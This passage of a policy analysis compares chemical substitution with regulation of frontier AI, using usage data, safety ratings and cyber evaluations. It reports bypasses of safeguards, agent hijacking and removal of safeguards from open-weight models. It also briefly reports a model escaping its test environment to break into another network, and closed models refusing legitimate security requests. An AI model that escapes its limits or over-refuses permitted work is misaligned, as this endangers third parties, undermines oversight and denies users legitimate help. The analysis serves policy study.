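In Europe, an application to keep using a chemical on REACH's Authorisation List must include an analysis of alternatives. For persistent chemicals that build up in living things, the Commission may grant permission only if the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. By 2020, companies had applied to continue more than 200 uses, and the Commission had refused very few.

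HBCD went through this process too. In 2014, thirteen companies applied to keep using it in polystyrene insulation, arguing that they could not yet get enough of the new polymer. The Commission agreed in January 2016, but only until August 2017, which gave manufacturers a deadline to finish switching.

In 2016 the European Commission allowed a supplier to keep selling toxic yellow and red lead chromate pigments for several uses, including road markings. Sweden sued, arguing that alternatives were available. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were lacking, even though the law already required it to compare them.

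The fall in the use of listed chemicals, described earlier, doesn't show whether the required comparisons led firms to better substitutes than they would have chosen anyway.

### Delay, industry data and missing options

Critics of alternatives assessment object that a known harm continues while officials compare alternatives. EPA's *Partnership to Evaluate Flame Retardant Alternatives to HBCD* shows that the partnership identified its candidates by May 2011, within two months of starting, but did not publish its final report until June 2014. But GAO warns that removing a product quickly can bring in substitutes whose risks are largely unknown.

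Simple rules can save much of the time spent comparing alternatives. *No Need for Regret* (Thomas and Marshall, 2026), by two specialists at a Massachusetts toxics institute, advises companies never to replace one halogenated cleaning solvent with another. It describes an electronics company that moved from perchloroethylene to 1-bromopropane to keep its equipment, and later had to switch again, to a water-based cleaner. Following the rule would have avoided the first switch. The rule might also exclude an occasional harmless solvent, but that matters little where water-based cleaners work.

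Assessors also depend heavily on companies for data. Few measurements existed for one of the TBBPA derivatives, so EPA estimated most of its ratings from the other. When regulators accept limited data, production can grow quickly before anyone checks whether a chemical is safe. According to EDF (2016), annual production of each of Firemaster 550's two brominated ingredients eventually exceeded a million pounds. Scoring rules that penalize missing data help, as does independent testing. University researchers found that the HBCD replacement could break down, and their later tests found little toxicity. The manufacturer's criticism of their methods was also useful, even though the company had a financial interest.

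The objection that comparisons favor products already for sale is harder to answer. EPA's HBCD report describes other insulation materials, including blankets and aerogel, but does not assess them or compare them with polystyrene foam. If the group had defined the function as insulating a building safely, it would have compared mineral wool directly with the polymer. Similarly, the National Research Council's framework allows for redesign but concentrates on replacing one chemical with another. Comparing only flame retardants would not have led to California's revised furniture standard.

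### When to act first

Suppose an immediate restriction would push users to a mediocre substitute and cut annual harm by 25% for 20 years. It would prevent the equivalent of five years of the original harm. If officials first spend three years comparing options, only 17 years remain, so the restriction would have to cut annual harm by at least 29.4% to prevent as much, which it would easily do if they found a much better substitute.

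But officials can often restrict the product now and compare alternatives at the same time. If users spend three years on a substitute that cuts harm by 25% and then 17 years on one that cuts it by 40%, they avoid the equivalent of 7.55 years of the original harm (3 × 0.25 + 17 × 0.4). Waiting three years for the comparison avoids only 6.8. Acting first is better when the likely substitute is at least somewhat less harmful and users can easily switch again. It is also better when the use is unnecessary, because officials then have no alternatives to compare.

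Comparing alternatives first makes more sense when the likely substitute may be worse than the original, or when the switch is hard to undo. A company can change its cleaning solvent twice, at some expense, but insulation stays in a building for decades. A bad replacement for the flame retardant HBCD would have remained in walls and roofs long after manufacturers stopped using it.

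## Would burdens on frontier AI models move users to other models?

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models available at a given time. A rule that applies only to them could have the same side effect as a ban on one bisphenol or one insecticide, because people who give up a frontier model can turn to another model that does much the same job. The argument that such rules backfire has five premises:

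1. A burden makes frontier models more expensive, delays them or makes them unavailable.
2. Much of the lost use moves to models outside the rule.
3. Those models are less evaluated.
4. They do at least comparable harm per use.
5. The rule cannot be extended to them.

The premises don't quite guarantee the conclusion that the burden raises total risk. As with chemicals and e-cigarettes, total harm rises only if the diversion ratio times the relative harm exceeds 1, so total harm can fall even if premises 2 and 4 are both true.

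The argument also leaves out the benefit to people who keep using the regulated models, which may become safer. Suppose a testing requirement drives away 2% of use, and 80% of that moves to models three times as harmful. Total harm rises by 2.8%, but the requirement would cancel this if it made the remaining 98% of use about 3% less harmful. A complete ban on a chemical has no such benefit, because nobody still uses it.

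Premise 2 depends on which models the rule covers. Here the diversion ratio includes only usage that shifts to models whose developers would escape a general rule on frontier developers. In practice these are mostly Chinese *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

### Reporting duties, delays and withdrawals

A reporting duty requires a developer to publish its safety tests or tell a regulator about incidents, and customers may never notice it. A release delay holds back a new model while customers keep the ones they have. A sudden withdrawal takes away a model that people already use.

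A reporting duty could affect customers through the price, but it would have to be very expensive to change the comparison with Chinese models. Developers charge by the *token*, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists prices for two models from the American company Anthropic and for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai:

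| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of running the same set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

Fable 5's output costs 11.4 times as much as GLM-5.2's. If reporting added 5% to Fable 5's price, it would cost 11.9 times as much. Few customers who accept the current price difference would leave over that increase.

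Safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, can be more noticeable to customers than a reporting duty. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers". A press article, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, reports that the retention rules slowed Fable's adoption and says the Trump administration imposed them. But on the day the government first intervened, Anthropic had described retention as its own policy.

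### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

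The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its American customers, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone until July 1. Premise 1 held more strongly in this case than the order's wording required.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best evidence on where users went. Hua followed 297 software developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Programmers use GitHub to propose changes to shared code, called "pull requests". Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request that credits the model used.

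While Fable was available, 82.3% of the developers' pull requests that credited Claude named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Opus was an almost perfect substitute because developers could use it in the same tool at half the price.

The switch also seems to have done little harm to their work. Pull requests were 1.4 percentage points more likely to be accepted within a week when Fable was available, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release and 5.0 during the suspension. These measures are crude, because 95% of the pull requests in a sample were accepted by the same developer who opened them, but they suggest that most developers had no urgent reason to look for another supplier.

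Many of these developers did not return to Fable. In the two weeks after access resumed, only 26.9% of their Claude-credited pull requests named it. That figure is somewhat low because one developer used a custom credit line that named no model. Excluding those pull requests raises it to about 37%. Fable also came back with restrictions. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online study of the suspension, reports a weekly usage cap, a new billing system and automatic fallback to Opus 4.8 for some coding tasks. The fallback is a burden that diverts users, but to another model from the same company.

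### What the GitHub data omit

The 74.6% figure is not a diversion ratio, because Hua's main sample includes only pull requests that credit Claude. A developer who switched to GLM or an OpenAI model would have dropped out of it. Only about 1% of accepted Claude Code pull requests name a model in their description, and the sample includes no private company code.

Hua also collected every pull request the same developers opened, which puts rough limits on where the lost Fable use went. Claude-credited work made up 16.5% of these pull requests in Fable's first three days and 6.7% during the suspension. Fable's share fell by about 13.5 percentage points, while the share credited to Claude without naming Fable rose by 3.7 points. At face value, just over a quarter of the lost Fable use stayed with Anthropic. The data don't show whether the rest went to other companies' models, to Claude without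 a credit line, or to code written by hand.

But Claude-credited work had also been 6.7% of the total before Fable came out. Use in the first three days may have reflected a burst of curiosity, after which developers returned to their old habits. In that case, Anthropic lost none of developers' usual work to competitors. The share of lost Fable use that moved to other companies could therefore be from zero to about 0.7, and some of that would have gone to other American frontier developers.

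### GLM's rise on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, has data on competing companies. *Quantitative Analysis* used it to calculate each company's weekly share of tokens in June:

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 (Fable released, then suspended) | June 23–29 (the week after GLM-5.2's release) | Change over the last two weeks (points) |
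|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 points Anthropic lost after the week of Fable's release. If the suspension caused that shift, it would be a clear case of users moving from a restricted model to an open-weight Chinese one. However, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the suspension began, and several details suggest that GLM-5.2's release mattered more than the suspension.

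Hua found that developers stopped using Fable within a day, so any rush to GLM should have started that weekend. Instead, traffic to the existing model, GLM-5.1, fell from its usual 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday. It was 50 billion on Monday, then jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, the day Z.ai announced the new version. Fable users may have been waiting for a good enough alternative, but there is no sign that they wanted GLM before Tuesday.

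MiniMax, another Chinese company, lost 4.3 points of share over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic did, although no government had restricted its models. A popular new model can take share from any competitor. Anthropic's 3.1-point loss is also measured from a week in which Fable's release had raised its share, and compared with the week before that, it lost 1.5 points. Because OpenRouter was growing quickly, Anthropic still handled more tokens there in late June (about 5.6 trillion a week) than before Fable's release (about 4.6 trillion).

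The shares are approximate. GLM's starting share was above zero, since 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2% of the total. The analysis also probably covers only part of the traffic, because it counts 29 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's release, while Digital Today reports OpenRouter's own figure as 47.1 trillion.

### Price was already moving users

American companies had been switching to Chinese models for months before the directive. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz (2026). Their share was above 30% in every week from February 8, 2026, four months before the suspension, and peaked at 46%. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60–90% cheaper than the leading American ones.

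Chinese models also took the lead among all OpenRouter users before the suspension. They ranked first for the 30th week in a row in the week ending November 22, with 111 of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so their lead began around the start of May.

Companies that switched mostly give cost as the reason. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, which Lindy's chief executive called "10x cheaper" (Michigan Public, 2026, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*). Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, ahead of the payroll for more than two dozen employees. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Its chief technology officer also pointed to lower cost (Nolan,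 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

The suspension may still have added to the trend. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models' share among American firms on OpenRouter had reached 58% by mid-July, above the 46% peak reported by CNBC. But the release of GLM-5.2 and the price difference could explain the increase by themselves, and nobody has separated the three effects.

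The price evidence supports one part of the argument, because it shows that many customers will use Chinese models if the savings are large enough. It weakens another part, because these customers might have switched even without a rule on frontier models. If so, the rule would not be the cause of any harm from their new models, but a before-and-after comparison that ignores the existing trend would attribute all of that harm to the rule.

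### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, since they have chosen a service that makes changing models easy. Its figures also omit requests sent through developers' own services, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as the investor Tunguz notes.

This group is small. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, reports in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that only 5.8% of the American businesses that paid for AI in June used platforms like OpenRouter. These platform users spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical AI customer. Of these users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so they were adding cheaper models more often than replacing Claude.

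Ramp's figures show no shift away from Anthropic during the suspension. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June to 42.4%, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports 43.5% for July. The share using model platforms rose from 5.8% to 6.1% over the same month, no faster than earlier in the year.

Ramp counts paying customers, though, so a company that moved most of its work to GLM but kept one Claude subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer. Revenue is more sensitive to such partial moves. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable, and then rebounded. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that Anthropic "retook the lead" from OpenAI that month in card payments handled by Slash. Some of June's lost spending may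 therefore have gone to OpenAI, another closely watched frontier developer.

Fable was also a small part of Anthropic's business. Even in July, when the model was available again, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. If OpenRouter's customers used Fable at a similar rate, losing all of that use would have cut Anthropic's share there by about 1.2 points. The suspension alone therefore can't explain the 3.1-point fall, unless Fable's share of use on OpenRouter was much higher in its first week.

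### Italy's ChatGPT ban and age checks

Older restrictions on digital services suggest that people may get around a rule when it leaves them no good legal substitute. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers on GitHub with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose significantly, so many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT itself. Hua cites later work by the same researchers in which experienced developers' overall output did not change.

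People were able to get around Italy's restriction because ChatGPT remained available in other countries. Nobody could have reached Fable 5 that way in June 2026, since Anthropic had switched it off worldwide. A national restriction might therefore send fewer people to substitutes than a global withdrawal would, but it might also reduce use of the restricted model less.

American age-verification laws for pornography sites come closer to testing premise 2, because some sites comply and others don't. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states with and without such laws. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant one rose by 48.1% and searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

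These percentages alone don't give a diversion ratio, because the two sites may have started with different numbers of searches. If they started with the same number, the ratio would be about 0.94. If the noncompliant site started with half as many, it would be 0.47. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Still, the result shows that a large share of users can move outside a rule when the alternative is free and nearly identical.

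Most business customers of AI companies cannot switch so easily. Taboga points out that they often buy a model as part of a larger service, with contracts, support and other software built around it. Some also distrust Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in 2025, and Quartz reports that developers worry about data security. Companies can avoid sending data to China by running an open-weight model themselves or through an intermediary, but that takes some work. However, most of the large companies in Okta's data already used more than one AI platform in June 2026, so they had an alternative.

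### How much use would move

No study has measured the diversion ratio for any of these burdens, so the ranges below are judgments based on the evidence above. The last column gives the relative harm at which total harm would stay the same, not counting any improvement in the regulated models.

| Burden | Use lost | Diversion ratio | Break-even relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | very little | 0.2–0.6 | 1.7–5 |
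| Release delay of up to six months | little | 0.05–0.3 | 3.3–20 |
| Sudden withdrawal of one model | all use of that model | 0.05–0.35 | 2.9–20 |
| Sudden withdrawal of all frontier models | nearly all frontier use | 0.6–0.95 | 1.1–1.7 |

The ratio for a reporting duty is fairly high because anyone who leaves over a small price increase must care a lot about price, and the cheapest capable models are mostly Chinese. American developers also sell cheap models, which keeps the ratio from being higher. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that growth in token use came mainly from these American models, including Anthropic's Sonnet series. But so few people would leave that even a high ratio would have little effect on total harm.

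During a short delay, most people would keep using the previous model from the same company. OpenAI held back several new models in late June under government pressure and then launched GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI's share of businesses in Ramp's data was 39.5% in June and 39.7% in July. That delay lasted only weeks, so it is weak evidence about longer ones.

Based on the GitHub data, up to about 0.7 of the use lost when a single model was withdrawn could have left Anthropic. Some of that was probably unlabeled Claude work, code written by hand or use of OpenAI's models, so half of it, 0.35, is a reasonable upper limit for the share that moved to models a general rule wouldn't cover. GLM's traffic didn't jump before June 16, which suggests the share was nearer the bottom of the range. Repeated withdrawals could raise the share, because customers would start to prepare for the next one. Woodward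 and Rogoyski already advise governments without domestic frontier developers to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

If every frontier model disappeared at once, users couldn't fall back on Opus 4.8, and most who still wanted a capable model would have to switch to one the rule doesn't cover. The age-verification results suggest that many would. But the suppliers of those models might not be able to serve them all at first. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

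A long release delay could have almost the same effect as withdrawing every frontier model. Experts cited by Michigan Public put Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. If a rule delayed new American models for longer than that, Chinese developers could release equally capable models first, and customers who wanted the best model available would have to switch to them.

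## Are the models users would move to less evaluated, and more harmful?

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, it published results for coding and other skills but none for hacking ability or safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, later tested both. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that testing finished on July 8, about three weeks after the release, and the results came out on July 17. GLM had already gained a sizable share of use on OpenRouter by then, so the developers who switched to it in June did not have this information.

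Moonshot's models have followed a similar pattern. It released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and outside researchers later published their own, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. CAISI published results for an earlier version, Kimi K2 Thinking, 36 days after its release. But for Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published preliminary results a week after the release, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

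American frontier developers do much more testing before release. Anthropic reports that its staff, outside firms and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

The latest independent ratings also support premise 3, that the substitutes are less evaluated. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence available by June 3. These are three of the six categories:

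| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ |
| xAI | D− | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

All three Chinese developers rated by the index failed on risk assessment, as did France's Mistral. The index did not rate Moonshot. But the best grade was only a C+, and the reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests.

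An F for risk assessment mostly reflects a data gap. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai and Alibaba scored better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks and how companies handled past incidents. A developer can therefore publish little about risk and still make a model that does fairly well when others test it.

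Outsiders can also evaluate these models faster than they evaluated chemicals. Firemaster 550 was on sale for about a decade before evidence on its health effects in mammals appeared. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 with its provider's filter and with no filter, less than four weeks after release. Premise 3 is therefore strongest in the first weeks after a release. That is also when a developer decides whether to publish the weights, and later tests can't reverse that decision.

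### Does testing attract regulation?

If published tests give regulators evidence to act on, careful developers could be penalized because their models are better studied, as makers of well-studied chemicals are. The suspension of Fable 5 looks like an example. By Anthropic's account, the narrow bypass that led to the suspension was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. GLM-5.2 would attempt such work without a bypass.

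However, Anthropic says that someone had shared a possible bypass with the government, and it doesn't suggest that its published tests prompted the order. Fable may also have been treated differently because of its capability. It is the safeguarded successor to Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on CAISI's test of turning known software flaws into attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. A broad bypass of Fable would therefore expose more dangerous abilities, although Anthropic says the one shared with the government exposed none that were specific to Mythos.

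The US government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI share more information than most of their rivals, but they also make some of the most capable models. A correlation between openness and regulation would therefore prove little, like Wagner's correlation between studies and lawsuits.

Comparing equally capable models whose developers publish different amounts of information would give better evidence. It would indicate a penalty for openness if regulators restricted the more open developer more often or cited its own reports as grounds, or if developers cut back on tests after a rival's findings led to a restriction. A rule based on companies' own ratings would create the penalty directly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave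 the model a "Critical" rating for hacking ability. A developer that never tests for hacking ability has no such rating to disclose.

### What the government tests found

Government testers have measured hacking more thoroughly than any other danger from these models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker can take it over in 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete.

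Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% but far behind the leading US models. It never managed to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious result, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

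The testers had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the US models to measure what they could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did.

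*CyberDualEval* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested ten models on 1,290 cybersecurity tasks and found an even sharper difference in refusals. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, while the three open-weight models refused ten, five and none of them. The closed models' refusals included 157 lower-risk requests. Such broad safeguards may themselves push security professionals with legitimate work toward open-weight models.

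Closed models' safeguards can also fail. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### Capability is also the hazard

An AI model needs the same skill to find a flaw whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Farmers can often make up for a weaker insecticide by using more of it, but a weaker AI model may fail at a task no matter how many times someone runs it. A less capable substitute can therefore be less harmful even if its safeguards are worse.

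The gap in capability was much wider by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any Chinese model, but Kimi K3 would probably fail, since it succeeded only once on the much easier network.

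AISI tested Astra with its safeguards off, so the results show the model's capabilities rather than what the public can get it to do. Zorz (2026) also notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, and that a configuration error gave the models better access than AISI had intended.

Open-weight models may not stay this far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models made in 2026.

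### Harm to ordinary users

A weaker model can be more harmful to ordinary users, because its mistakes also cause harm. When CAISI had models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2's versions passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Ordinary users also face *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file and the user's AI model follows them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people attacked 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. Some models were far more resistant than others, but the more capable ones were not consistently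 safer. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models.

Relative harm is probably near 1 or a little above for people who move to GLM-5.2, and it may be higher for those who move to DeepSeek. By the estimates in the previous section, withdrawing a single frontier model raises total harm only if relative harm is at least 2.9, so harm to ordinary users would probably not rise in that case. If every frontier model were withdrawn, the break-even would be only 1.1 to 1.7, and the relative harm of these substitutes could exceed that.

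Some users would also benefit from the switch. AISI notes that a company can run an open-weight model without sending any data to the developer.

### Malicious users

Attackers can choose the least guarded model whatever the rules on frontier models are, so a rule can displace only those who would otherwise have used a frontier model. Some attackers do use frontier models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign, conducted almost entirely by AI, that Anthropic reported in late 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude.

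For these attackers, which model would do more harm depends on how skilled the models are and how well the frontier safeguards work. In the simulated company network, the best closed models succeeded in about 65% of attempts with their outer safeguards off, while Kimi K3 succeeded in 10%. The table assumes that Kimi K3's safeguards stop no attacks and that every successful attack does the same damage.

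| Share of attempts that frontier safeguards stop | Successes per 100 attempts, frontier model | Successes per 100 attempts, Kimi K3 | Relative harm of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a complete bypass) | 65 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 85% | 9.8 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 10 | 15 |

Kimi K3 is more harmful than frontier models only if their safeguards stop more than about 85% of misuse attempts. If they stop 95%, Kimi K3's relative harm is 3.1, so total harm would rise if more than about a third of the malicious use that frontier models lost moved to Kimi K3. Nobody has measured that share, and attackers may be more willing to switch than businesses.

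The figure for Kimi K3 is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Attackers can also retry cheaply. AISI estimates that a long run in the simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, repeated failures could alert defenders.

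These numbers apply to small, poorly defended networks. Against a target like Zero Energy, relative harm would be close to zero if the open-weight models can't get in. A rule that keeps attackers from using Astra could therefore protect well-defended organizations while moving some attacks to weaker ones, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer.

### Loss of control

A model can also do damage by acting outside the limits its developers or users set. The best-known cases involve frontier models. OpenAI reports that its models accessed the public internet during third-party cybersecurity tests, under conditions that did not reflect ordinary use. Booz Allen describes a July 2026 incident in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's network.

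A model has to be very capable to do this, so relative harm is probably below 1 while the substitutes are weaker. A developer that does little testing would have few such incidents to report, so the evidence is lopsided. The Future of Life Institute gave no developer above a D+ for preparing for catastrophic risks, including loss of control: Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six developers an F.

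### Nobody can recall downloaded weights

The strongest argument for premise 4 is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, but nobody could switch off GLM-5.2, because anyone may have a copy. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

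Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easy the model is to misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on their own data, and standard tests often missed the change.

The danger from an open-weight model can grow after its release. Booz Allen argues that the risk depends on the whole system, including the tools and instructions around the model, and people can keep improving those for years. As with PFAS, regulators can't withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than the first tests suggested. But an old model may become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders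 to prepare.

The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights strengthens the case against a rule on frontier models only if the rule leads to more, earlier or more capable releases. GLM-5.2's weights would be just as permanent if no Fable customer had switched. A rule could still contribute to future releases indirectly, because customers who move to Z.ai's paid service help fund its next model. Nobody has measured that effect. It would probably be small after a three-week suspension, but it could become the most important drawback of a rule that sent many customers to Chinese developers for years.

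## Can AI rules cover the likely substitutes?

Premise 5 fails if a rule on frontier models can also apply to foreign and open-weight models and regulators can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act already applies to both. It binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork, but not models that pose "systemic risk".

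The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, may fall below that threshold. People who alter a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, yet they can remove its safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, creates another gap. It takes much less computing than training from scratch, so a distilled model may be more capable than the number of operations used to train it suggests.

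Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to recall an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### American rules

The US federal review deliberately excludes the likely substitutes. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers of the most powerful models may let the government examine them for up to 30 days before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the White House then limited the review to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, which leaves out open models and less capable closed ones.

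Even if open models were not excluded, a "state-of-the-art" test could miss dangerous models that trail the leading ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A threshold fixed at Mythos Preview's capability level would have covered Z.ai's model, but one that rises with the leading models might never cover it.

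California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It has no exemption for open-weight or foreign models. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A Chinese developer could fall below either threshold, and California would struggle to collect a fine from one that ignored the law. New York passed a similar law in 2025.

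### The dispute over Chinese models in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Press reports suggested that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

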